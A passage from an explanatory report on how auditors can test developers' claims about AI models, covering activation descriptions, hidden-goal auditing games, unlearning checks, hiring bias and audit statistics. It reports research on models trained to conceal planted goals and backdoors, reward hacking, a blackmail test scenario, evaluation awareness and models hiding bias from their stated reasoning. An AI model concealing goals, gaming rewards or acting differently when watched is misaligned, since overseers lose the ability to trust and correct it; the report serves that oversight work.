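The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but has no equivalent check for claims about what the model believes or wants.

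Anthropic found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. They limited the increase by training the verbaliser to convey the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single activation.

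More seriously, the two copies might develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right descriptions, and that the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Anthropic had looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which did little harm to the reconstruction. But a false statement keeps its meaning in French, so a code made of false statements could pass that test. Training the model under study differently fixed the problem in the artificial setting, but an auditor cannot do that to a finished model.

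The method can also miss things. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less evaluation awareness than the model's own words, partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens from each long transcript. The verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor.

### From a hypothesis to a test

A model has too many possible directions for an auditor to find a hidden goal by steering along each one. Reading methods can narrow the search to a hypothesis by providing features and descriptions, but interventions are needed to test whether the model acts on what these reveal.

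Suppose a description says "known reward model bias" while the model adds chocolate to a recipe. The model may be adding chocolate because it expects a reward, or it may have learned the habit separately, with the recipe merely activating a representation of the Oxford paper. An auditor could edit the description to say that reward models penalise such additions, without mentioning chocolate, and steer the model along the difference. If the model expects a reward, it should add chocolate less often and show the other biases less often too, including the five it was never trained to exhibit. Little should change if it has only a habit. Random vectors of the same length and edits on unrelated subjects would serve as controls.

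A null result would be hard to interpret, because the steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer. In the rhyming test, replacing the activation failed on Opus 4.6 but consistently worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Prompting the model is sometimes a better next step than an intervention. To find out whether a model praises only Anthropic researchers, an auditor can ask it to review the same work for different people. The AuditBench agent confirmed its leads this way. Claims about why a model behaves as it does, including claims about its goals, require an intervention.

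### Do planted goals resemble natural ones?

Auditing games measure success at finding goals that researchers planted, but a developer's claim is about unintended goals, which might arise gradually over months of training.

Natural goals are probably harder to find than planted ones. A planted goal often comes from training documents that state it in words, while a natural goal may have no such document. Planting also tends to leave a compact trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the behavioural changes in AuditBench models were concentrated in one dominant direction of the weight change. The AuditBench researchers warn that a concern may be harder to detect if it emerges more diffusely.

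Comparing a model with its earlier version is also easier when they differ only by a little extra training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how activations differ between models trained to conceal a secret word and their original versions, and recovers the word in most cases. The method performed worse than the best alternatives at detecting the broader misalignment that can follow from narrow training.

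Researchers can also make planted goals more realistic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model acquires its fault in roughly the way a real model would, its internal representations should roughly match too. The project studies misalignment that develops when a model learns to cheat for reward, without documents that specify its goals. The reward model game is also somewhat realistic in this way, since real models do learn to exploit flaws in their reward models.

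Planted goals can even be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train the models to conceal them, while an accidental goal might be visible in ordinary replies. The language switching in Opus 4.6 is direct evidence that a reading method can help explain a fault nobody planted, though answering in Russian is a much simpler fault than pursuing a concealed goal.

The strongest evidence that success in the games may not carry over to natural goals comes from the games themselves. Changing the training method can cut the success rate from 51.3 to 22.2 per cent for the same 14 behaviours, so a rate from one kind of planted model is a poor guide to the rate for a natural goal produced by a different process. An auditor could get a more relevant estimate by planting goals in copies of the developer's model, using several methods that include the developer's usual reinforcement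 learning, and mixing in unaltered copies. The lowest success rate among those methods would be a safer value for s than the average, though a natural goal could still be harder to find than any of the planted ones.

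## Checking that knowledge was removed or an attribute is not used

Regulators also encounter claims that a model does not contain or use something specific. For example, a company may say that it has removed dangerous or private knowledge from a model, or that its hiring system does not use race or sex. Unlike with claims about hidden goals, the auditor knows what to look for, but still has to decide what evidence would show that the knowledge remains or the attribute is used.

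### Deleted knowledge and blocked knowledge

Suppose a court orders a company to remove a patient's medical history from a model. Retraining without those records would be expensive, so the company adjusts the finished model instead, a process researchers call unlearning. The adjusted model may have lost the information, or it may still contain it but no longer use it.

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that unlearning should mean making the model resemble one trained without the data. Making certain answers less likely, or teaching the model to refuse, does not meet that standard. A model that meets the standard may still be able to answer, because a model trained without the data might work out the answer from the remaining data.

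An auditor can investigate the difference by copying activations or weights between the original model and the treated one. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this with two models of 7 billion parameters, after using two common unlearning methods on ten well-known concepts per model. They treated each MLP layer as a memory:

MLP output = coefficients × value vectors

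The value vectors hold facts. The coefficients, which the layer calculates afresh for each prompt, set how much of each value vector to use. The researchers restored different parts of the treated model to their original state, five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original model after restoring / distance before restoring)

where distance is the mean squared difference between the two models' logits.

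| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs in later layers | Above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

The first row proves little by itself, because restoring a memory has no visible effect if the model no longer uses it. The last row is stronger evidence. The treated model kept its own value vectors and still came close to its original answers, so unlearning had left those vectors largely usable. However, the restored coefficients came from a model that could still produce the answers, so they may have supplied some of the information.

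The more the treatment changed the models' answers about the chosen concepts, the more it also changed their answers to unrelated questions.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether editing the layers where a model looks up a fact removes the fact more effectively than editing the components that most affect the model's output. They trained three models to give the wrong sport for chosen athletes. In a relearning test, up to 63 per cent of the original answers returned after edits to components found by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. In the models edited using causal tracing, probes on early layers could still identify the right sport almost perfectly.

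The gap described earlier between locating a fact and editing it may therefore depend on how researchers locate the fact. But this relearning comparison comes from only one task. On the other tasks, the answers returned too easily or hardly at all, regardless of which components the researchers had edited.

### Scoring how much remains

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned the comparison between models into a score. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in a reference model trained without the data. The procedure has four steps:

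1. Copy the reference model's activations at one layer into the original model, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. A large fall means that the original model holds knowledge there that the reference model lacks.
2. Repeat this with the treated model's activations.
3. Divide the second fall by the first, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
4. Average these ratios over all layers where the first fall exceeded 0.05, giving more weight to layers where it was larger.

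In one case, the right answer was "historical fiction", and the researchers had trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered that answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the treated model's lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge remained. A method that only reads activations, by applying the model's final output step to each layer, gave a score of 0.801. Unlearning apparently changed the form of the information so that the output step could no longer decode it, although the original model's later layers still could.

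Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 others, using 30 models that had seen the data and 30 that had not. Theirs separated the two groups best, correctly ranking a random pair, one from each group, 97.1 per cent of the time. They also found that a single treatment can erase some kinds of answer more than others. One model scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on names, book titles and other answers, so an auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would have greatly overestimated the erasure.

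These results come from one benchmark with short factual answers, and the comparison of scores used a model with only about 1 billion parameters. Developers also rarely have a reference model trained without the data. Without one, they can use the second step alone, which ranks treated models in nearly the same order but can't show how close any of them is to real deletion.

*TULIP* (2026) raises another problem with patching: a receiving model that has already learned the fact may supply the answer itself. The first step of the scoring method partly guards against this. If the original model can supply the answer even with the reference model's activations, the log-probability hardly falls and the layer drops out of the score. *TULIP* instead patches into a model that never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, which varied widely between inputs, that model could turn the patched activations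 into the answer just as well. Late layers therefore seem to help express answers in general, and a treatment that changes only those layers may leave the knowledge in place.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features and reached a similar conclusion, that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, without losing unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times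 as much as models treated after training. But they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

Later work has refined the approach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models tested, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* (November 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the subject during training, which made models more than twice as resistant to later retraining as filtering alone did.

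*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined the unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete after training. An auditor could compare the model before and after the deletion, since one training run produces both versions. So far the researchers have tested the method on harmless substitutes, such as knowledge of Spanish.

A model's resistance to retraining, however, does not show that knowledge was removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that a model can become slower than a filtered one to learn harmful material, even when no further data is left out and its outputs do not change. It also proves that if a developer filters out every harmful sample, the weights carry no information about those samples. The model may still contain some knowledge about the harmful task, because safe data can support it.

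### What would refute a claim of removal

A claim of removal fails if the treated model shows clearly more knowledge of the material than a model that was never trained on it, provided the test did not supply the answer. If no such model exists, the auditor could compare the treated model's accuracy on the removed facts with its accuracy on equally obscure facts that were never in the training data. For the patient's medical history, the auditor could invent patients with similar names and illnesses. If the model is more accurate about the real patient than about the invented ones, some of the history probably remains.

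A search that finds nothing supports a much narrower claim. If an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen facts and recovers none, the true recovery rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent for similar facts and the same interventions. The rate could be higher with another intervention, and the auditor cannot try every combination of components, replacement values and prompts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing a set of tests does not rule out unknown paths or amount to a formal guarantee.

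A guarantee would need a proof, such as the one about complete filtering, and that proof assumes that the developer filtered out everything. An auditor has to check this in the training records. The same survey separates claims about a model from claims about a whole system. If a company deletes the patient's history from the model but leaves it in a database that the assistant searches, the history is still in the product.

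### From pronouns to job applications

Researchers used interventions to study how gender affects a model's output before they used them to check unlearning. In 2020, Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probability of "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer, with that of "was caring", which makes her the nurse. Across such prompts, swapping the pronoun's gender raised the ratio of the two probabilities by an average of 25 per cent in GPT-2 small and 105 per cent in the largest version. The increase was only 7 per cent in an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, so most of the bias came from training.

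Those experiments measured stereotypes in text, whereas Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview applicants whose names suggested a race and sex, and every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and White applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in four open models.

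The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The largest gaps were about 12 points. Any bias favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

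The models' explanations showed none of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then found directions for race and sex in the open models, using a separate set of artificial examples. Projecting these directions out badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, so the researchers instead moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

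x′ = x + (b − r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction and b is the midpoint. Making this change at every layer and token left gaps that were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a similar idea. They used distributed alignment search to find a 500-dimensional part of Gemma 2B's activations that represented race, then replaced each applicant's values there with the average. On university admissions, this cut their bias score by 57 per cent. But the acceptance rate fell from 62 to 58 per cent for White applicants and rose from 50 to 63 per cent for Black applicants, so the gap shrank but now favoured Black applicants.

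In a hiring task, completely removing the race representation reduced the bias score to zero because the model rejected every applicant. When the researchers presented admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the averaging cut the overall acceptance rate from 41 per cent to under 4 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask for a bias score and for each group's acceptance rate, measured with profiles in several formats.

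### Changing the name and changing the direction

Swapping the name on an application measures the name's effect through every route in the model. It includes anything else the name suggests, such as age or social class. Changing an internal direction tests whether one representation can influence the decision, wherever the model got the information. The results can differ:

| Does swapping the name change the decision? | Does changing the race direction change it? | What the auditor can conclude |
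|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The name matters, and the direction may carry its effect. Neutralising the direction should then shrink the gap. |
| Yes | No | The name works by another route, or the direction does not represent race. |
| No | Yes | The model can act on the direction, but the name had no overall effect on these applications. |
| No | No | These tests found no sign that the model uses race. |

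Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, report a case close to the third row. They found a direction for a person's expertise in three open models. Steering Gemma-2-2B along it changed the model's hiring rate from 49.6 per cent to 74.6 per cent in one direction and to 24.8 per cent in the other. Applicants of different races and sexes had different average positions along such directions, but the models hired them at similar rates. The steering shows that large changes in this representation affect hiring decisions. The similar hiring rates suggest that the differences between groups were too small to affect the decisions on those résumés, or that something offset them.

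Proxies complicate both tests. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Swapping names could not have revealed this, because the résumés had none. Neutralising the race direction, which came from other data, greatly reduced the gap. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college, although a college also suggests prestige and region.

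Suppose instead that a model has learned from postcodes that people in certain districts leave jobs sooner, and it marks them down without representing their race. If Black applicants are more likely to live in those districts, they will get fewer interviews, but neither swapping names nor changing the race direction would reveal the problem. To find it, the auditor would have to swap postcodes too and compare outcomes for real applicants.

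### What would refute a claim that the system ignores race or sex

The claim that a model does not use race or sex fails if changing only an applicant's apparent race or sex shifts its decisions by more than an agreed margin, and control changes do not. One realistic setting where this happens reliably is enough. An internal intervention can support the finding if neutralising the direction that represents the attribute in the model's activations removes the gap, and equally large changes in random directions do not.

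Audits need controls because their design can affect decisions as much as race does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. But the models nearly always classified transparent audits as audits, and their bias toward the first candidate was as large as any demographic effect in the study.

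No finite set of such tests can prove that a system never uses race or sex, because the next job advert may bring out a bias that the earlier ones did not. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in an advert led models to favour non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit had the opposite effect. An audit that mixed the two kinds of advert might find no average effect. Finding no bias on race and sex also doesn't rule out bias on other attributes. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

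Internal tests have the same limit, because the model may represent race along a second direction, or not as a direction at all.

### How this relates to discrimination law

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and usually requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the needs of the job don't adequately justify it.

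A name swap is closer to the first test because it shows whether the same application does worse under another name. An intervention can add evidence about how the model reached its decision. Neither shows what the employer intended, whether anyone knew about the bias, or whether a person reviewed the model's recommendation before rejecting the applicant.

For disparate impact, the relevant outcomes are those of real applicants, whose qualifications, colleges and postcodes differ as well as their names. A common first measure is

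adverse-impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most successful group

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US federal agency, uses four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning line. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit in which an openly available decision model fell below it. The ratio depends on how selective the employer is, as these invented rates show:

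| Most successful group | Other group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 11 points | 0.86 |
| 50% | 39% | 11 points | 0.78 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 2.4 points | 0.95 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 2.4 points | 0.76 |

A gap of 2.4 points would be within the range that remained after Karvonen and Marks's intervention. With that gap, an employer that interviews half of its applicants would be well above the line, but one that interviews a tenth would be below it. A developer that reports only the gap in percentage points has therefore not shown that its system would pass.

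Falling below the line does not settle a case either, because the employer can argue that the practice is necessary for the job. The other side may reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well, and an intervention could be useful evidence for that reply. If neutralising a direction narrows the gap for real applicants and the system still picks equally good candidates, the employer will find it harder to argue that it had no alternative.

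## Judging the evidence and writing the audit finding

An auditor uses a sample to measure an intervention's effect. Another auditor who used different prompts, replacement values or settings might get a different number. Before writing a finding, the auditor has to know how much the result depends on these choices, and what it would prove if it held up under different ones.

### How much results vary

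Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their tasks were the sentences about Mary and John, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a later year. They measure the importance of a connection between components by its average indirect effect over pairs of prompts. Each pair gives its own value, so the average depends on which pairs the researcher draws. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, they calculated every connection's effect exactly instead of estimating it from gradients, and the effects still varied widely between sentences of the same kind. Gradient estimates added further errors.

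The team also repeated whole circuit searches on 100 datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with some prompts repeated and others left out. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. In other tests they paraphrased the prompts, changed the replacement values, or took medians instead of means. Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits, and no search method was consistently more stable than the rest. To compare two circuits, they calculated

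overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an overlap of 60 / 140, or 0.43.

Circuits are less stable than the measured effects they are based on because a search either keeps or drops each edge. If a search keeps every edge whose average effect exceeds 0.09, an edge with a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.02 will pass in about 69 per cent of samples. If a circuit has ten such edges with independent errors, the search will keep all ten in only about 1 sample in 40.

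The same search procedure can give different circuits on different data. This is a separate problem from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit the same data equally well. An auditor can ask the developer to rerun the search on resampled prompts and report how often each component appears, then rely mainly on the components that nearly always appear.

For a single component, the auditor needs both the average effect and its spread. If the effect has a standard deviation of 2 logits across 400 pairs, the average has a standard error of 0.1. The average is then quite precise, but the component's effect on any one prompt may be far from that average.

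### Stopping early and following up failures

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. Auditors may prefer to look at results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. If they check the interval at ten evenly spaced points, it has about a 19 per cent chance of excluding the true value at least once, rather than 5 per cent.

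Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a remedy from statistics called a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals that remains valid however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop. The auditor must first choose a score between 0 and 1 and state the population of prompts and interventions over which to average it. With n tests and a permitted error rate of δ, the simplest intervals extend this far on either side of the average:

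number of tests fixed in advance: √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

free to stop at any time: √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The second formula gives each possible stopping point a small share of the permitted error, and all the shares add up to δ.

Suppose a developer claims that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry at least 90 per cent of the behaviour on the Mary and John task. The auditor copies their clean activations into counterfactual runs and measures how much of the clean logit difference returns. In Asiaee's experiment with 13 heads, the average was 0.972. With a δ of 0.05 and 2,000 tests,

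δₙ = 0.3 / (9.87 × 4,000,000) = 7.6 × 10⁻⁹

half-width = √(19.4 / 4,000) = 0.070

The lower limit is 0.972 − 0.070 = 0.902, which narrowly confirms the claim. If the auditor had committed to exactly 2,000 tests, the half-width would have been 0.030, so the freedom to stop early more than doubles the uncertainty.

These formulas allow for scores scattered anywhere between 0 and 1, but nearly all the actual scores were close to 1. A second type of confidence sequence takes advantage of this clustering. It assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value of the true average. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on whether the next score will fall above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. The auditor can therefore rule out every value whose gambler reaches £20.

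With this method, Asiaee needed 102 tests to confirm a recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 using the simpler formula. Confirming 0.95 took 357 tests, while 2,000 were not enough with the simpler formula.

#### Choosing the next test

An auditor who sees a failure will want to try more tests like it, but this distorts the average. Suppose a tenth of the agreed interventions change a variable A, and the developer's explanation fails on 20 per cent of those and on none of the others. The true failure rate is 2 per cent. The auditor now takes 30 per cent of the tests from A alone and draws the other 70 per cent as before. A makes up 37 per cent of the tests, and the raw failure rate rises to 7.4 per cent. To correct this, the auditor multiplies each result by

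weight = share of the agreed population / share of the tests

The weight is 0.1 / 0.37 = 0.27 for A and 0.9 / 0.63 = 1.43 for the rest. The weighted failure rate is again 2 per cent (0.37 × 0.2 × 0.27). The auditor must decide how to draw each test before seeing its result.

Using past failures to choose new tests gives the auditor more examples to study but can delay the verdict. Asiaee compared this method with random sampling, running each five times. Confirming a good explanation took a median of 3,800 tests with this method and 1,217 with random sampling. Refuting a poor explanation took 118 and 88 tests, respectively.

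Searching many components also calls for a stricter standard for each one. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, testing each at the 5 per cent level would still flag about seven on average. Dividing the allowed error probability δ by 144 for each head keeps the chance of any error across the whole search at or below δ. With the number of tests fixed in advance at 2,000 per head, this increases the confidence interval's half-width only from 0.030 to 0.047.

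#### What the numbers depend on

The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee removed half of one layer's units from a network that classifies handwritten digits. He then made matching internal swaps in the original and smaller networks and counted how often they gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. A developer could truthfully quote either figure, so the auditor should settle the interventions before anyone sees results.

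Clipping a score to the range from 0 to 1 can hide problems too. A patch that restores 140 per cent of the behaviour counts as 1, and one that makes the answer worse counts as 0. An auditor should also publish the unclipped scores, so that readers can see any that fall outside the range.

### What a precise result leaves open

A confidence sequence shows how large an effect is, and Asiaee stresses that it cannot show whether the proposed explanation is right. That depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect means what the researcher says it means. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report a good score instead of stating these conditions. Adapted to the methods in earlier sections, their main examples are:

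| Result | Assumption that the result does not test |
|---|---|
| Patching a component restores the answer | The patch acts through a route that the model ordinarily uses |
| Steering an autoencoder feature changes behaviour | The feature is a real unit of the model's computation |
| A learned direction passes most swap tests | Training found a variable that the model uses, rather than a convenient way to produce the right outputs |
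| Ablation changes nothing | The ablation removed every copy of the information |

The second assumption is already in doubt. Lin and Liu cite an experiment that compared a large and a small autoencoder trained on the same model. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. The features an auditor treats as basic units may therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

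Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They then had two people code 30 papers, and the coders also found no such section. The second result is weaker than it sounds because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. The first audit did search the main texts, but only one person coded the papers, which were hand-picked. Depending on how the researchers settled disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim.

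The case for disclosure doesn't depend on those counts. Economists already expect a paper with a causal claim to explain why its data can support it, and Lin and Liu want a similar norm with five parts. Authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each;
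4. test each core assumption, show what happens if it is wrong, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could satisfy the third part with boilerplate. The fourth part is harder to fake because a developer who relies on a null result from ablation, for instance, would have to look for backup components or describe what evidence of them would look like.

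### From checklist to report

Poor comparability has already caused confusion among researchers. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network performs a mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue for shared guidelines. Their draft checklist for activation patching has ten steps:

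1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and don't leak the answers.
4. Check that the counterfactual prompts look like normal input and measurably change the behaviour.
5. Check that the metric fits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the size and location of the patch match the claim.
7. Measure the clean and counterfactual runs before patching.
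8. Reproduce some of the reported effects.
9. Repeat the test with other metrics, counterfactuals, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal interpretation, look for redundant or opposing components, and record the limits.

The checklist's example is an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The study's prompts are realistic, its patches are well chosen, and the auditors can reproduce its main results. But it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. The central claim fails, and the auditors ask for a new study with metrics registered in advance.

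Reproducing the results did not expose this error, because the auditors repeated the same unsuitable measurement. An audit needs both the eighth and ninth steps. Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass their checklist and still be wrong, and they expect the guidelines to change as researchers learn more.

Together, the norm, the checklist and the statistics suggest what an audit report must contain:

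- **The claim:** the developer's exact words, the testable version, and the result that both sides agreed would refute it.
- **The model:** the version tested, and the evidence that it is the deployed one.
- **The access:** what the auditor could read and change, who paid, and what the developer withheld or redacted.
- **The test:** the prompts, interventions, replacement values and metric, with the number of tests and the rule for stopping.
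- **The results:** the effect and its interval, the spread across prompts, the reruns, and every component or setting that the auditor tried.
- **The controls:** random components, equally large disturbances, unrelated tasks, and a case where the method should detect an effect.
- **The assumptions:** what has to be true for the conclusion to follow, and how the conclusion would change otherwise.
- **The materials:** the code, prompts and seeds, or the name of an independent body that has checked them if they must stay secret.

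The list of assumptions will also be useful after publication. Lan and colleagues propose tools that trace each claim to the evidence it depends on and alert readers when part of that evidence is discredited. Even without such tools, a regulator could search old reports for findings that rely on a method later found to be faulty.

### From the model to compliance

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The guide is about benchmarks, but these questions suit interventions just as well. A compliance auditor must also ask what the law or policy requires.

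Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it. A single counterexample can refute a claim that an attribute never affects a model's decisions, if the effect exceeds the agreed margin on fresh runs and does not appear in the controls. If a company claims only that the average effect is small, a large effect on one prompt does not refute the claim, and the auditor has to estimate the average.

The auditor also has to check which claim the counterexample contradicts. A patched run can refute a claim that the model cannot do something, or that a component has no influence, but a claim about what customers experience needs evidence from ordinary runs.

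The evidence supports a claim only for the inputs, interventions and model version tested. If the auditor sampled the inputs at random, it also supports the claim for other inputs from the same population. A finding about short English prompts does not cover long conversations in Turkish. The tools may also give misleading results because of how the model's internals were shaped, whether deliberately or as a by-product of training.

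A well-supported finding about a model does not settle whether the company complied. A false claim may be lawful if the company made it in good faith, as under California's SB 53, and a company that skipped a required test has still failed to comply even if its claims are true. The auditor can establish what the model does and give that finding, with the dates on which the company learned of earlier results, to whoever judges the company's conduct.

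### Choosing the level of assurance

Apollo Research bases many of its principles for embedded evaluators on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Financial auditing distinguishes two levels of assurance, which is a useful convention for wording conclusions.

After a full audit, accountants give reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. They word it positively, saying that in their opinion the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. After a review, which relies mainly on questions to management and analysis of the figures, they give limited assurance. They word this negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. If they find serious and widespread errors, they give an adverse opinion. If they can't get enough evidence, and the missing evidence could affect the accounts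 as a whole, they decline to give an opinion.

AI auditors could adapt these forms:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The effect exceeds the agreed margin and passes the controls | "The claim is false under the following conditions." |
| The whole interval lies inside the margin, for an agreed population of prompts | "In the auditor's opinion, the average effect on such prompts is within the margin." |
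| A broad search found no effect | "The tests described here revealed nothing that contradicts the claim." |
| The interval crosses the margin, or the method missed a known effect | "The evidence does not settle the claim." |
| The claim is about conduct, or the auditor lacked the necessary access | "The auditor gives no opinion." |

Negative wording will suit most claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal. It can still mislead, because a careless search can also find nothing. The auditor should therefore report how often the same search found deliberately planted effects. No standard yet specifies how many prompts, interventions or successful detections either level of assurance requires, so an auditor who uses those terms should define them in the report.

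For the invented shopping assistant, a short finding might read:

> The auditor tested the claim that a sponsor's name does not affect the assistant's product advice. The test used 400 pairs of English prompts, each comparing two products, and the model file the company supplied on 3 March. Naming the sponsor moved the advice towards its product by 0.03 logits (95 per cent interval −0.04 to 0.10), within the agreed margin of 0.2. In the auditor's opinion, the claim holds on average for prompts of this kind. The stronger claim, that the assistant takes no account of its sponsor, failed the agreed test. Copying the output of the attention heads in layers 18 to 24 from runs that named the sponsor moved the advice by 0.46 logits (0.38 to 0.54). Repetition of the name explains about 0.11 of this. The conclusion assumes that the copied output acts through routes the model also uses in ordinary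 runs. The auditor did not test long conversations, other languages or the shop's system prompt, and gives no opinion on them.

The company could truthfully quote the first paragraph in an advertisement only if it kept the phrases "on average" and "for prompts of this kind". An auditor may want the right to approve such quotations.

### The dispute over interpretability as audit evidence

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, make an ambitious case for using interpretability in this way. They want auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers to rely on causal evidence from inside the model, because behavioural tests can miss unsafe reasoning that happens to produce good answers. They propose designing models for inspection, with separable parts, permanent records of internal states, and built-in support for interventions. An insurer could then examine how robust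 a model's safety-critical circuits are before setting a premium.

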